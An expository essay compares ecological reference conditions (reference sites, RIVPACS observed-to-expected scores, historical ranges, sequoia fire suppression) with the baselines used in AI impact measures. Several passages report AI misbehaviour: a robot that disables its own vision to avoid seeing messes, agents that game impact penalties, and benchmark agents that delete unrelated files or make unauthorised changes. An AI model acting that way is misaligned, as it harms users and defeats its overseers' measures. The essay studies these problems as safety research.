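# Undisturbed reference states in ecology and what they teach about AI impact measures

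## Measuring an agent's impact and measuring ecological disturbance

An impact measure is a rule for quantifying how much an artificial agent has changed its surroundings. Researchers in AI safety proposed such measures because a designer cannot list in advance everything an agent should leave alone, and a general penalty for change might replace that list. Any such measure needs a reference, which is a description of how the surroundings would be without the agent. Ecologists need the same kind of reference to judge how a dam has changed a river or a farm has changed a meadow, and theirs must describe systems that burn, flood and regrow without human interference. The two literatures developed separately, and no published work appears to apply the ecological work to impact measures, so the parallels between them are inferences rather than findings of either field.

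### Side effects and their price

Most work on impact measures concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which behaviour brings it reward. A *state* is a full description of the environment at one moment. An *action* is a move open to the agent. The present state and the action determine the probability of each possible next state. The *reward* is a number the agent receives at each step under a rule the designer wrote. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and training adjusts it to collect as much reward as possible over time.

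Work on impact adds a special "do nothing" action, often written *noop*. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives it the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. For a program that produces text, *Low impact agency* (2023) suggests an empty string. Doing nothing can be harmful. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an agent driving a car on a highway, where inaction probably ends in a crash.

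In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described the problem that impact measures are meant to solve. They imagined a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer could penalize breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can foresee every kind of damage. A reward that covers one aspect of a large environment gives the robot no reason to protect the rest, so it can cause major disruption for even a tiny gain on the task. Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be bad on average, because side effects disturb a status quo that may already reflect what people want.

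Victoria Krakovna, in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), defined a side effect as an impact on the environment that is unnecessary for the agent's objective. "Unnecessary" is the hard word. An agent that has to get from A to B can walk around the vase and lose a few seconds. An agent that has to make an omelette cannot avoid breaking eggs. Both breakages are irreversible, so a flat ban on irreversible change would save the vase and rule out the omelette, however much reward the omelette carried. Krakovna and colleagues therefore put a price on change instead of forbidding it. At each step the agent receives

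total reward = task reward − β · d(current state; baseline)

The term after the minus sign is the impact penalty. The baseline is the state we compare the current state with, d is the deviation measure that turns the difference into a number, and β sets how much each unit of deviation subtracts from the task reward.

Suppose a broken vase and a broken batch of eggs each count as a deviation of 1, the shortcut through the vase gains 0.5 in reward, and the omelette gains 50. Any β between 0.5 and 50 then produces the wanted behaviour in both cases. If the shortcut gained 60, no β would work, because any β low enough to permit the omelette would also permit the broken vase. The formula permits an effect when the reward gained exceeds the penalty, whether or not the effect is necessary, so it relies on unnecessary effects usually gaining little reward. Choosing β also takes outside knowledge.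 Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 for each penalty in each environment, and kept the value that did best on a score of the designer's true preferences, which the agent never saw. A designer who already had such a score for the real world would hardly need the penalty.

### Two separate choices

The baseline and the deviation measure are independent parts, and a designer can combine any baseline with any measure. The literature has three main baselines:

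- The *starting-state baseline* is the environment as it was when the agent began.
- The *inaction baseline* is the environment as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since it began.
- The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the environment as it would be now if the agent had done nothing in place of its last action only.

These remain the standard options. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) considers the same three and adopts the stepwise one. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) use a baseline similar to inaction, the world in which nobody ever managed to turn the AI on. This differs slightly from a world with an idle agent, since even an idle machine can change how people around it behave.

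The simplest deviation measure is state distance, which compares the features of two states directly. Other measures compare what an agent could still bring about from each state, such as which further states it could reach. The result can depend on how the designer describes the state. Amodei and colleagues note that a spinning fan can be described as either a constant environment or a constantly changing one.

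Keeping the baseline and the deviation measure separate helps show which one to replace when an agent behaves badly. Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of the two in small grid worlds and attributed some bad incentives to the baseline and others to the measure. For example, the baseline is at fault when an agent stops other people's activities to keep the world as it found it, and the deviation measure is at fault when an agent treats a hundred broken vases as no worse than one.

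Current language-model agents also cause side effects. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for cases where a coding agent finishes a benign task but deletes unrelated files or weakens access controls along the way. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured similar side effects in 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and tickets, each with an explicit set of changes that the user has authorised. Eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, attempted each task once. The agent made a change outside the authorised set in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Many of these runs involved ambiguous requests that the agent should have asked about before acting. Without the ambiguous tasks, the rate among successful runs falls to 4.1%.

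That benchmark does not need any of the three baselines. Nothing in its simulated office changes unless the agent changes it, so a checker can extract the agent's changes and compare them with the list. The method works only if somebody can write the list and the agent is the only source of change, and neither condition holds for ecologists.

### Disturbance, pulse, press and succession

Ecologists use the word "disturbance" without implying that anything has gone wrong. White and Pickett (1985), in *Natural Disturbance and Patch Dynamics*, give the usual definition. A disturbance is a "relatively discrete event in time" that disrupts the structure of a population, community or ecosystem and changes the supply of resources, the surfaces on which organisms can grow or the physical surroundings. A fire started by lightning qualifies, as does clearing land with a bulldozer. White and Pickett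 deliberately included destructive events that are normal to the system. Where such events recur, ecologists speak of a disturbance regime, and Harvey, Hart and Cansler (2022), in *The disturbance regime concept*, treat both natural and human-caused disturbances as key drivers of ecosystem change.

An "undisturbed" reference in ecology therefore includes natural disturbance. Landres, Morgan and Swanson (1999), in *Overview of the Use of Natural Variability Concepts in Managing Ecological Systems*, call the variability that disturbance produces a vital attribute of nearly all ecological systems. A forest that has always burned, but no longer does because people put the fires out, is under human influence. The reference excludes the human share of disturbance, but ecologists disagree about how much of it to exclude.

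Disturbances also differ in how long they last. A *pulse* is a short event such as a storm or a fire, while a *press* is a sustained one such as chronic drought or a warming climate. *Transient dynamics and nonlinear fitness* (Jaggi, Tuljapurkar and colleagues, 2026), which credits the terms to Bender and colleagues, shows how the two are connected in a population with several ages or life stages. Undisturbed, such a population settles into fixed proportions. A pulse shifts these proportions by z. At each later step, a matrix Q, which depends on the species' rates of survival and reproduction, shrinks the deviation, so that it runs z, Qz, Q²z and so on towards zero. A press amounts to a new pulse at every step, so the remaining deviations add up to z + Qz + Q²z + …. For small disturbances, this sum settles at a value other than zero, and the population therefore settles into new stable proportions.

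The difference between a pulse and a press is easier to see with single numbers in place of matrices. Suppose each push is 10 units and 60% of any deviation survives to the next year. After a pulse, which is a single push, the deviation goes 10, 6, 3.6 and dies away. Under a press, which repeats the push every year, it goes 10, 16, 19.6 and levels off at 25. The old condition remains a sensible baseline after the pulse because the population is returning to it. Under the press, the population settles 25 units away and stays there for as long as the press lasts, even if nobody does it any further harm. If the press is a changing climate and we want to measure a local farm's impact, comparing the population with its old condition attributes the climate's effect to the farm.

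Jentsch and White (2019), in *A theory of pulse dynamics and disturbance in ecology*, treat pulse and press as ends of a continuum. They describe an event by seven quantities, including its magnitude, its duration, the rate of recovery and the total effect over time. An impact penalty reduces these to one number per step. Whether an event is a pulse or a press also depends on the observer's timescale. In an example from *Fundamentals of Microbial Community Resistance and Resilience*, a falling tree may be a press for the microbes in the soil beneath it and a pulse for the plants nearby.

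*Succession*, the orderly change of a community as some species establish themselves and others replace them, often follows a disturbance. Axelson (2020), in teaching slides on California's forests, names disturbance and succession as the two basic elements of continuous change in a forest, and reserves "primary succession" for areas that start out essentially lifeless. Succession is a problem for any fixed reference because a community can change a great deal without anyone acting on it, as when a burned hillside turns from grass to shrubs to trees.

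### What would be there anyway

Researchers in both fields have to say what a system would be like without the disturbance, when the system also changes on its own. Ecologists and AI researchers have described this difficulty in almost the same words. *Translating Ecological Integrity terms into operational language to inform societies* (2018) observes that change from human impacts overlaps with natural dynamics, and that an estuary, which nature disturbs constantly, can look degraded even without human pressure. Amodei and colleagues warned that an AI agent penalized for distance from the initial state would resist every source of change, "including the natural evolution of the environment". Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, a set of test environments with patterns that grow and die by themselves, object that a starting-state baseline "counts all natural dynamics as side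 effects".

Suppose a meadow holds 40 shrubs when a gardening robot arrives. Succession alone would bring it to 55 within a few years, but with the robot at work it holds 50. The change of +10 since the start combines a natural drift of +15 with a robot effect of −5. Measured against the inaction baseline, the robot's penalty is correctly 5 shrubs. Measured against the starting state, its penalty is 10, and would have been 15 if it had never touched a plant. With the starting-state baseline, the robot does best by cutting every new shrub, because the penalty is zero when the meadow has 40.

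The subtraction is trivial once somebody supplies the 55. But no one ever observes the 55, because the robot was there.

### Where the comparison is weak

An AI researcher can sometimes compute what would have happened without the agent's actions. Krakovna and colleagues had a perfect model of their grid worlds and used it to look up what doing nothing would have led to. Wainwright and Eckersley run a copy of the starting state forward without the agent. An ecologist studying a dammed river can observe only what happened with the dam, and often has no comparable undammed river. Much of ecological method substitutes for the second run that a simulator provides, so an agent that has the simulator does not need those substitutes.

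This advantage shrinks quickly outside the laboratory. Even in SafeLife, random elements make every run different, so Wainwright and Eckersley had to replace the single do-nothing state with a sample of 1,000 states. Two such samples, with no agent in either, still differed by roughly 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells. Lindner and colleagues point out that in a chaotic environment almost any action makes the world diverge from its do-nothing version, so a penalty strong enough to matter also discourages ordinary actions. An agent working in a real office or on a real road has no perfect simulator of its surroundings, so people designing impact measures get closer to the ecologist's position as the measures approach practical use.

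A more persistent difference is that an agent in training adapts to the measure used to score it, because the impact penalty is part of the objective that training optimises. The fish and sediment in a river do not respond to the index ecologists use, though the people who manage the river may have reasons to improve its score. Amodei and colleagues describe a cleaning robot, rewarded for an environment free of messes, that disables its own vision so that it finds none. A penalty for measured change encourages similar tricks. The agent's operator can also have a motive to manipulate the measure. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme that charges the operator according to the effects of the agent's actions. The contract specifies the "do nothing" action in advance, so that the operator cannot wait to see the charge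 and then pick whichever default makes it smallest.

Ecology's failures with reference states tell us more about AI impact measures than its successes do. If a reference state misleads ecologists because the system drifts, even though nothing in the system is trying to exploit it, it should mislead at least as badly when an optimiser is. Successes carry over less well because even an index that has tracked river health for decades has never been tested against an optimiser searching for its loopholes.

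The two fields also differ on whether the baseline should include human activity. Landres and colleagues define natural variability by conditions "relatively unaffected by people", whereas AI safety keeps people in the baseline and removes only the agent. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) set the threshold for harm at the value that people would get if nobody deployed the agent. They note that continuing human activity may by itself move that no-agent world towards states that people prefer. An impact measure therefore has to include changes that an ecologist tries to exclude from the reference, such as a growing town or a newly drained field.

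## What ecologists mean by an undisturbed reference condition

Ecologists who assess rivers and wetlands need a reference partly because the law requires one. One objective of the US Clean Water Act is to restore and maintain the "biological integrity" of the nation's waters. *Setting Expectations for the Ecological Condition of Rivers*, a set of workshop slides from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives the usual definition of this term: the species in the water, their diversity and how they function together are comparable to those of natural habitats in the same region.

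The European Union's Water Framework Directive of 2000 requires member states to bring their waters to "good status", measured relative to undisturbed conditions. As Free, Poikane and colleagues (2024) describe in *Climate change and ecological assessment in Europe under the WFD*, each biological measurement becomes a ratio that is close to 1 at the reference condition and close to 0 at worst, and the ratio puts the water body in one of five classes from "high" to "bad". Member states have developed 423 biological methods for this, all of which need someone to specify what the river or lake would contain if it were undisturbed.

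*The reference condition* (Hawkins, Olson and Hill, 2010) compares an undisturbed benchmark with the control group in an experiment. A control should match the assessed site in everything except human influence, and there should be enough controls to show how much undisturbed sites vary. An inaction baseline is a control in the same sense, although an AI impact measure usually has only one.

### Five conditions under one name

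The EPA slides list nine terms then in circulation, among them "pristine", "natural", "expected" and "attainable", under the heading of a confusion of terms. They summarise a paper by John Stoddard and colleagues (2006), *Setting expectations for the ecological condition of streams*, which separated five conditions that people had been calling "reference":

| Condition | What it describes | Where the estimate comes from |
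| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference condition for biological integrity | No human disturbance at all | Inference, since hardly any site qualifies |
| Minimally disturbed | Almost no human disturbance | Existing sites that meet strict fixed limits, often in wilderness |
| Historical | The state at a chosen past date | Old records, or fossils in lake mud |
| Least disturbed | The best condition still available in the region | The best of the existing sites |
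| Best attainable | What good management could achieve, given money and public will | Least disturbed sites, adjusted for better management |

The important difference is between minimally disturbed and least disturbed sites. A minimally disturbed site has to meet an absolute standard, and some regions have no such site. The least disturbed condition, labelled "Best of What's Left" in the slides, describes the least damaged sites in a region, so every region has some, however damaged it is.

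Whether a stream passes an assessment can depend on which reference standard is used. Suppose a stream in farmland has 16 kinds of insect larvae. Records from before the land was farmed suggest 30, and the few minimally disturbed streams of the same type have 26. The least disturbed streams in the district have 15, and might reach 20 with fenced banks and less fertiliser. The farmland stream passes the least disturbed standard and fails the other three, so an official could truthfully report either that it equals the reference or that it has lost almost half its kinds of insect larvae.

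The available evidence often determines which standard an assessor uses. A team that samples only streams in an intensively farmed district will get a least disturbed condition, whatever standard it intended to use. Assessors have more choice with lakes, because lake sediment keeps datable remains of the organisms that lived there before people altered the water. Rivers and streams rarely leave such a record. Assessors can also reason from ecological theory. For streams in the Mid-Atlantic Highlands, the EPA slides plot the number of native fish species against the area each stream drains and add a line of maximum richness, showing the number expected in a stream of that size.

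### The observed-to-expected score

The best-known method for turning reference sites into a number comes from British rivers. RIVPACS, the River Invertebrate Prediction and Classification System, predicts which small animals a sampler should catch at a given spot if people had barely disturbed it. Clarke and Murphy (2006), in *Effects of locally rare taxa on the precision and sensitivity of RIVPACS*, describe the model for Great Britain, which uses 614 reference sites. It works as follows:

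1. Biologists sample every reference site in the same way in spring, summer and autumn. They kick up the riverbed in front of a net for three minutes and search by hand for one more.
2. A clustering program sorts the sites into groups that have similar animals.
3. A statistical model learns to predict a site's group from its physical surroundings.
4. For a new site, the model gives the probability G_j that the site belongs to group j.
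5. Let q_ij be the share of reference sites in group j where samplers found taxon i (a taxon is a species or a family). The probability of catching taxon i at the new site is then p_i = Σ_j G_j q_ij.
6. The expected number of taxa, E, is the sum of all the p_i. The score is O/E, where O is the number that the sampler actually found.

The predictors in step 3 have to be features that people do not usually alter, such as elevation. If the model used the amount of fertiliser in the water, it would predict a poor community for a polluted river, so the river would score well even though its community was poor. An AI baseline estimated from the current environment has the same problem, since the agent may already have changed the features used in the estimate.

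Suppose a site has a 75% chance of belonging to group A and a 25% chance of belonging to group B. A mayfly that occurs at every site in group A and at 60% of the sites in group B has a capture probability of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.9. If four other species have probabilities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the expected number of species, E, is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 3.5. If a sampler finds two of the five species, the site's score is 2/3.5, or 0.57.

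With only five species, that is weak evidence that the site is heavily damaged. If the species occur independently, a site in perfect reference condition would yield two or fewer of them 15% of the time. Assessors therefore use more species and judge a score by how widely scores vary among the reference sites.

Van Sickle's *Intro to O/E modeling* describes a stream survey in the western United States. At 98 least disturbed streams, samplers found on average 17.1 of 27 common species. A simple model uses that average as the expected count for every stream, so a stream with 14 of the species scores 14/17.1, or 0.82. Van Sickle treats a stream as out of reference condition if its score is more than two standard deviations from 1. The simple model flagged 18% of the other streams, and a RIVPACS-type model that allowed for elevation, channel width and three other natural features flagged 23%.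 (The two percentages cover slightly different sets of streams.) The simple model has less power because it treats natural differences between streams as noise, which widens the band of acceptable scores. However, 88 of the 676 other streams lay outside the range of the RIVPACS-type model's reference sites, where its predictions may not be valid.

In impact-measure terms, E is the baseline and the ratio is the deviation measure. The baseline is an average over many undisturbed sites rather than a single state, much like the sample of do-nothing states in SafeLife.

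The ratio throws away a good deal of information. In the example above, a site scores 0.57 whether a sampler finds only the two most likely species or only the two least likely, though the second result is 24 times rarer at an undisturbed site. Ecologists also disagree about whether to count rare species. The Australian version of the model leaves out taxa with a capture probability below 0.5, on the grounds that they add noise, while the British version keeps them. Clarke and Murphy found that the animals most sensitive to pollution tend to have low capture probabilities, so a high cut-off can remove the species that would have revealed the damage. In their data, however, the power to detect stressed sites from the number of taxa barely changed for cut-offs up to 0.7, so the choice may not matter much.

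### How few sites qualify

A score of 1 means that a site is as good as the reference sites, so the meaning of the score depends on how good those are. Herlihy, Kentula and colleagues (2019), in *Striving for consistency in the National Wetland Condition Assessment*, describe the search for reference sites in EPA's 2011 survey of 1,138 wetlands across the contiguous United States. Air pollution reaches every site, so they did not expect to find any free of human influence. They screened each wetland for ten signs of disturbance, including ditches, nearby farming, heavy metals in the soil and alien plants.

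The researchers began with a limit of zero for every sign of disturbance except alien plants, which could make up 5% of the plant cover. Enough sites passed in four of the ten groups of wetlands. In the other six, they loosened the limits until roughly 15–25% of the group passed. They ended up with 277 least disturbed reference sites, of which 170 showed none of the signs and so counted as minimally disturbed. Most of the 170 were in estuaries.

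The figure of 277 out of 1,138 is not an estimate of the share of American wetlands in good condition, because the sample included 150 sites that experts had picked for looking promising, and the researchers had adjusted the limits to produce a share of about that size. The figures are also specific to 2011. EPA's *National Wetland Condition Assessment* covers two later surveys, in 2016 and in 2021–22.

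Of the 150 sites the experts picked, 78 failed the screening for reference sites, and 10 of those fell into the most disturbed category. Herlihy and colleagues also describe a Danish attempt in which none of 128 streams chosen in advance as references met all the criteria, and only 3 met a looser version. The Danish researchers concluded that Denmark needed another way of establishing a reference, and did not recommend relaxing the criteria.

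The American survey accepted worse reference sites where it had to. Among marshes and other non-woody inland wetlands in the West, no site was minimally disturbed. A reference site there could have 20% alien plant cover and, on average, about one human disturbance in each plot that the field crew checked around it. Herlihy and colleagues warn that "good" may mean less in such a group than in one with cleaner reference sites. Readers can't simply correct for this because, according to *A national-scale vegetation multimetric index (VMMI) as an indicator of wetland condition* (2019), the pass marks reflect both natural differences between wetland types and the quality of the reference sites. A low pass mark could come from either.

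A relative standard can fall a long way if even the best sites degrade. Suppose the best 20 of a region's 100 wetlands have 40 native plant species each, and a wetland is in good condition if it has at least 80% as many, or 32. Drainage then halves the number of species in every wetland. The best 20 now have 20 species each, and the pass mark drops to 16. Every wetland that passed before still passes, so the survey shows no change even though each site has lost half its native plant species. An absolute limit would have revealed the loss, but it might also have left the region without any reference sites.

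Statistical correction has had mixed results. Hawkins and colleagues describe an attempt in a national stream survey to estimate how reference streams would have scored with less disturbance around them. After the correction, streams in the heavily altered centre of the country were still rated in better condition than streams in the less altered Eastern Highlands.

### Whether the state existed, can be known and stays put

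A fixed reference requires that the undisturbed state existed, that someone can find out what it was, and that it remains the right comparison throughout the assessment.

Most natural lakes and rivers existed before dams and sewage, so it is reasonable to assume they once had an undisturbed state, but somebody has to choose the date. The EPA slides list three candidates: before Columbus, before European settlement and before intensive agriculture. The same river may have looked quite different at each. A reservoir never had an undisturbed state, because without the dam there would be no lake. For reservoirs and other artificial waters, the Directive sets the objective of "good ecological potential", which is usually lower than the objective for natural waters.

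It is hard to find out what the undisturbed state was, and because reference sites are scarce, ecologists have turned to models that don't need them. Kopp, Stoddard and colleagues (2025), in *A model-based assessment of anthropogenic disturbance on lotic macroinvertebrate assemblages*, applied one to 1,748 American stream sites. They first trained a model to predict each stream's nutrients, salts and sediment from natural features and from human ones such as farmland, roads and mines. They then set the human features to the lowest values in the data, often zero, and used the model to predict the water chemistry and streambed. Another model predicted which invertebrates would live in those conditions. Depending on the region, 14% to 76% of streams had communities that differed from the prediction.

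Kopp and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction is very hard to check because there are few data from streams without human disturbance, which is also why they built the model. They dropped 77 sites where removing the disturbance would have taken the model too far outside its training data. They also allowed a little disturbance along the banks, because a limit of zero proved too strict to reveal differences between regions. They still had to choose a date for an undisturbed climate, and used the averages for 1900–1950. In the Northern Plains, the model often predicted fewer kinds of invertebrates without disturbance than with it, possibly because hardy animals do well in disturbed streams. A measure that assumes damage always removes species would score those streams as less damaged with disturbance than without it.

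Hawkins and colleagues describe the general difficulty as "damned if you do, damned if you don't". Modellers risk serious errors if they extrapolate beyond the observed sites, but without extrapolating they have no estimate of the undisturbed state. Ecologists can know that state well for some lakes and approximately for many streams, but they cannot test their estimates for heavily altered regions.

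The premise that the reference stays constant is the weakest of the three. Undisturbed systems vary from year to year, and the climate is now changing at every reference site, even the most remote. In 2010, Hawkins and colleagues expected climate change to spoil estimates of natural variability. By September 2025 it was a practical problem for European regulators, who met in Copenhagen to discuss it. Free, Varkitzi and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological status in a changing climate*, report that climate change was already affecting the official status of some water bodies in many countries. Officials had difficulty separating its effect from that of pollution and other pressures.

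One option was to give the water body a new type. If a river that used to flow all year now dries out in summer, officials can reclassify it as intermittent and judge it by the reference condition for intermittent rivers. Suppose the old reference condition had 20 taxa, the intermittent one has 12, and a farm upstream has removed 2 more, so that samplers find 10. The river scores 10/20 = 0.5 against the old reference and 10/12 = 0.83 against the new one. The new score isolates the farm's effect but no longer shows the 8 taxa lost to the changing climate. Another option was to keep the old reference and report how much of the shortfall comes from the climate. This shows both losses, but someone has to estimate the climate's share.

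Participants at the meeting disagreed about what the score is for. Many wanted objectives that water managers could meet, which favours updating the reference. Others wanted the score to record degradation from every cause, including climate. The member states considered a new type appropriate only where the change is permanent and irreversible, because a new reference breaks the time series and can look like lowering standards. AI designers face the same choice, and an inaction baseline is suitable for judging the agent but not the state of the world.

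The law that defines the reference can also change. In December 2025 the European Commission announced that it would revise the Directive by mid-2026, partly to ease access to critical raw materials. The European Environmental Bureau (EEB), a network of environmental groups, challenges that decision as maladministration in its *Complaint to the European Ombudsman* (2026).

### Matching the conditions to AI baselines

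Stoddard and colleagues wrote about streams, so the pairings with AI baselines here are inferences from the definitions. Each pairing fits badly in some respect.

The starting-state baseline is closest to the historical condition, since both use the state at a fixed date. The starting state is easier to record, because an AI designer can copy all of an office's files before an agent starts work, while an ecologist has to reconstruct a lake's past condition from its sediment. But an ecologist picks a date before the disturbance began, while the starting-state baseline uses whatever day the agent was switched on. If an earlier agent had already deleted half the files, the loss would count as normal.

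The world in which nobody ever deployed the AI resembles the minimally disturbed condition or, in its ideal form, the reference condition for biological integrity. The AI baseline and its ecological counterparts all describe the present without one kind of influence. Ecologists estimate this state from places that escaped the influence, and a designer without a simulator could estimate the AI baseline by comparing an office that uses an agent with similar offices that don't. This works while offices without agents are common. If nearly every office had agents, the comparison group would be the offices that used them least, which corresponds to the least disturbed condition. Even an office with no agents of its own might deal with customers and suppliers who use them, much as a remote wetland still receives polluted air.

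Some designers might prefer to compare the agent with a policy already known to be safe. This makes sense where inaction is dangerous. For a car on a highway, "stay in lane and keep your distance" is a better default than doing nothing. The ecological counterpart is the best attainable condition, because both describe the result of competent management rather than no management. The analogy is loose, since the best attainable condition depends on budgets and public will, while a safe policy is a specific procedure that someone can run and test.

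The stepwise inaction baseline has no counterpart among the five conditions. None of them accepts everything that happened before the latest action.

The least disturbed condition is the one an AI designer could adopt by accident. Suppose a company tests ten agents and adopts the best-behaved as its known safe policy. If that agent deletes three unrelated files a week, another agent that does the same damage will get no penalty. Herlihy and colleagues could at least say which of their reference sites met the original limits and which passed only after they loosened those limits. The company could likewise check its safe policy's side effects against a fixed standard before using the policy to judge other agents.

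## Why a range of natural variability replaced the single reference state

A single reference state makes sense if an undisturbed ecosystem always returns to one condition. The American botanist Frederic Clements believed that plant communities do this. In *Plant Succession* (1916), he compared a community to an organism growing to maturity. Bare ground passes through a set series of stages until it reaches the *climax*, a stable community determined by the regional climate. After a fire, the community goes back to an earlier stage and then grows towards the same climax. On this view, the reference condition for any site is the climax for its climate.

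Henry Gleason, another American botanist, objected in a 1926 paper that each species grows where its seeds happen to land and conditions suit it. In his view, a community is a temporary overlap of species with similar needs. Two sites with the same climate can have different communities, and neither is the correct one.

Fossil pollen later supported Gleason. *Historic Variability* (Millar, 2014) describes how species moved as the last ice age ended, some by hundreds of kilometres, and formed communities with no modern counterpart. Even California's giant sequoia groves are recent in their present form. *Reference Conditions for Giant Sequoia Forest Restoration* (Stephenson, 1999) reports that sequoias, which can live for more than 3,000 years, began to increase sharply relative to pines only about 4,500 years ago. By the 1990s many ecologists held a *non-equilibrium* view, which treats disturbance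 and change as the normal condition of ecosystems.

Land management was slower to change. In 1941 the conservationist Aldo Leopold wrote that a science of land health needs "a base datum of normality" (quoted in Swetnam, Allen and Betancourt, *Applied Historical Ecology*, 1999). In 1963 a committee led by his son Starker advised national parks to keep or recreate the conditions that the first European visitors had found.

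Managers who treat one fixed state as normal can end up fighting natural change. From the 1950s, managers in the American Southwest cleared pinyon pines and junipers with chains, fire and herbicides, assuming that grazing and fire suppression had let these trees invade the rangeland. But plant remains in old packrat nests show that Colorado pinyon has been spreading north for about 11,000 years, and it reached one site near Fort Collins only about 500 years ago. Swetnam and colleagues accept that grazing can turn grassland into woodland, but they argue that some modern "invasions" have natural causes, so managers need to know the history of a particular place before treating a change there as damage.

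### Fire suppression in the sequoia groves

Under the "10 AM rule" of the 1930s, American fire crews aimed to put out each fire by ten in the morning and keep it below 10 acres (4 hectares), according to *The use of historical range and variability (HRV) in landscape management* (Keane, Hessburg and colleagues, 2009). Suppression protected the existing trees, but it also removed a process that had shaped the forest.

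The evidence is unusually good for giant sequoias. A fire that wounds a tree without killing it leaves a scar in that year's growth ring. Researchers took more than 500 partial sections from dead sequoias in five groves and dated several thousand scars to the exact year. Stephenson reports that for at least two thousand years before Euro-American settlement, fires burned in parts of each grove every 3 to 8 years on average. The longest gaps were generally 15 to 30 years, and reached 40 to 60 years in small portions of some groves. By 1999 most grove areas had gone 100 to 130 years without fire, because settlement ended Native American burning and settlers put out lightning fires.

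Without fire, sequoias almost stopped reproducing, because their seedlings need the bare mineral soil and canopy gaps that fires had provided. White fir, which tolerates shade, filled the space beneath them. Photographs of one group of sequoias in Yosemite show almost no small trees around 1890 and a dense thicket of firs by 1970. Dead wood built up on the ground, with averages of 42 to 301 tonnes per hectare across 26 plots. The young firs could also carry flames into the crowns of the old trees.

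Nobody has reliable counts of trees per hectare from before settlement, but deliberate burns give a rough idea of how crowded the groves had become. The burns reduced the density of live trees by 47–81% on average, and most of the trees they killed were firs less than 30 centimetres thick. Stephenson warned that the groves now risked wildfires of a severity they had rarely experienced. The National Park Service later estimated that wildfires in 2020 and 2021 killed 13–19% of the world's large sequoias, although drought and heat contributed along with the accumulated fuel.

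Managers disagreed about how to repair the groves. Some wanted to restore the forest's old structure by cutting trees before bringing back fire. Others wanted to bring back fire and let it restore the structure. Cutting first requires detailed knowledge of the old structure, and most of the evidence has rotted. A fallen white fir has a half-life of 14 years, so about a thousandth of it remains after 140 years. The old fire intervals are much better known.

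Supporters of fire alone also argued that today's groves are within natural variation, because past groves must sometimes have looked like them by chance. Stephenson rejects this because no earlier period without fire was nearly as long as the recent one. But he found that fire alone restored several features. Burns opened gaps of about 0.1 hectares, similar to those inferred for earlier centuries, and within ten years the sequoias' share of the trees taller than 1.4 metres had more than tripled. Fire alone may not work everywhere. The sequoia groves had gone without fire for two to four times their longest natural interval, but some ponderosa pine forests in the Southwest had gone up to ten times theirs. Those stands can be so dense that any fire is likely to be unnaturally severe unless someone thins them first.

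An AI agent that is penalized for changing its surroundings could make the same mistake as the fire crews. If it blocks a routine process, such as a monthly deletion of old files, the system changes little from day to day but moves steadily further from any state it has been in before.

### From a target to a range

American land agencies began managing for whole ecosystems in the 1990s. At first they used historical evidence to set target conditions, but they later replaced each target with a range. Keane and colleagues call the single targets somewhat arbitrary, because each represents only one of the many conditions that fire and regrowth could have produced.

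Landres and colleagues define natural variability as ecological conditions relatively unaffected by people, and how those conditions vary across space and time, within a period and area appropriate to a stated goal. They base its use on seven premises. Species adapted to past conditions may fail under new ones, so staying close to past conditions should protect even species that nobody has studied. The past is also a useful standard for detecting human influence, and working within a site's history should cost less than working against it. Fires and insect outbreaks shape a forest, as rainfall does, and a landscape that loses its patchiness tends to lose species and become more vulnerable to the next disturbance. Managers need long records from many sites to learn what drives change at any one of them.

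The definition doesn't specify a period or an area, and Landres and colleagues insist that neither has a correct value in advance. A short period misses rare events, while a long one includes climates and species that are no longer relevant. One project in the Columbia River basin chose the last 2,000 years. People also disagree about whether burning by Native Americans counts as natural, and data can't resolve that disagreement. Landres and colleagues therefore want people to state openly the goals and value judgements behind a range. They also describe how people can abuse a range, as when some forest managers cited past fires and windstorms to justify targets for timber harvests, although logging and fire can have very different long-term effects.

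Whether a forest appears to be within its historical range can depend on the size of the area assessed. In an example from Keane and colleagues, Douglas fir now covers a 10-hectare stand where ponderosa pine used to dominate. The stand may appear to be outside its historical range when assessed alone, but it is unremarkable as part of a pine landscape of 10,000 hectares or more, because a landscape that size always had some patches of fir.

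### Why the plain range misleads

The simplest way to describe variability is to take the lowest and highest values on record. Landres and colleagues advise against using this range alone, because rare extreme events set its limits. The range also widens as records accumulate, even if the system never changes.

Suppose old forest covers on average 50% of an undisturbed landscape, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and the values follow a normal distribution. Statistical theory then gives the following widths for independent records:

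| Number of records | Expected width of the full range | Expected lowest and highest values | 5th to 95th percentile of the distribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3.1 standard deviations | 38% and 62% | 37% to 63% |
| 100 | 5.0 standard deviations | 30% and 70% | 37% to 63% |
| 1,000 | 6.5 standard deviations | 24% and 76% | 37% to 63% |

If logging has reduced old forest to 27%, the landscape is outside the range expected from 10 or 100 records but inside the range expected from 1,000. Yet an undisturbed landscape would have so little old forest only about once in 500 records. The percentile band, about 3.3 standard deviations wide, gives the same result however long the record is, although its limits are hard to estimate from only ten records. By definition, it also flags an undisturbed landscape 10% of the time.

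Some published methods use the plain range anyway. *Ecological Stability Properties of Microbial Communities Assessed by Flow Cytometry* draws a sphere around the average of the reference samples and treats a community outside the sphere as having left its reference state. The radius is the distance from that average to the farthest reference sample, so taking more reference samples tends to make the test more lenient.

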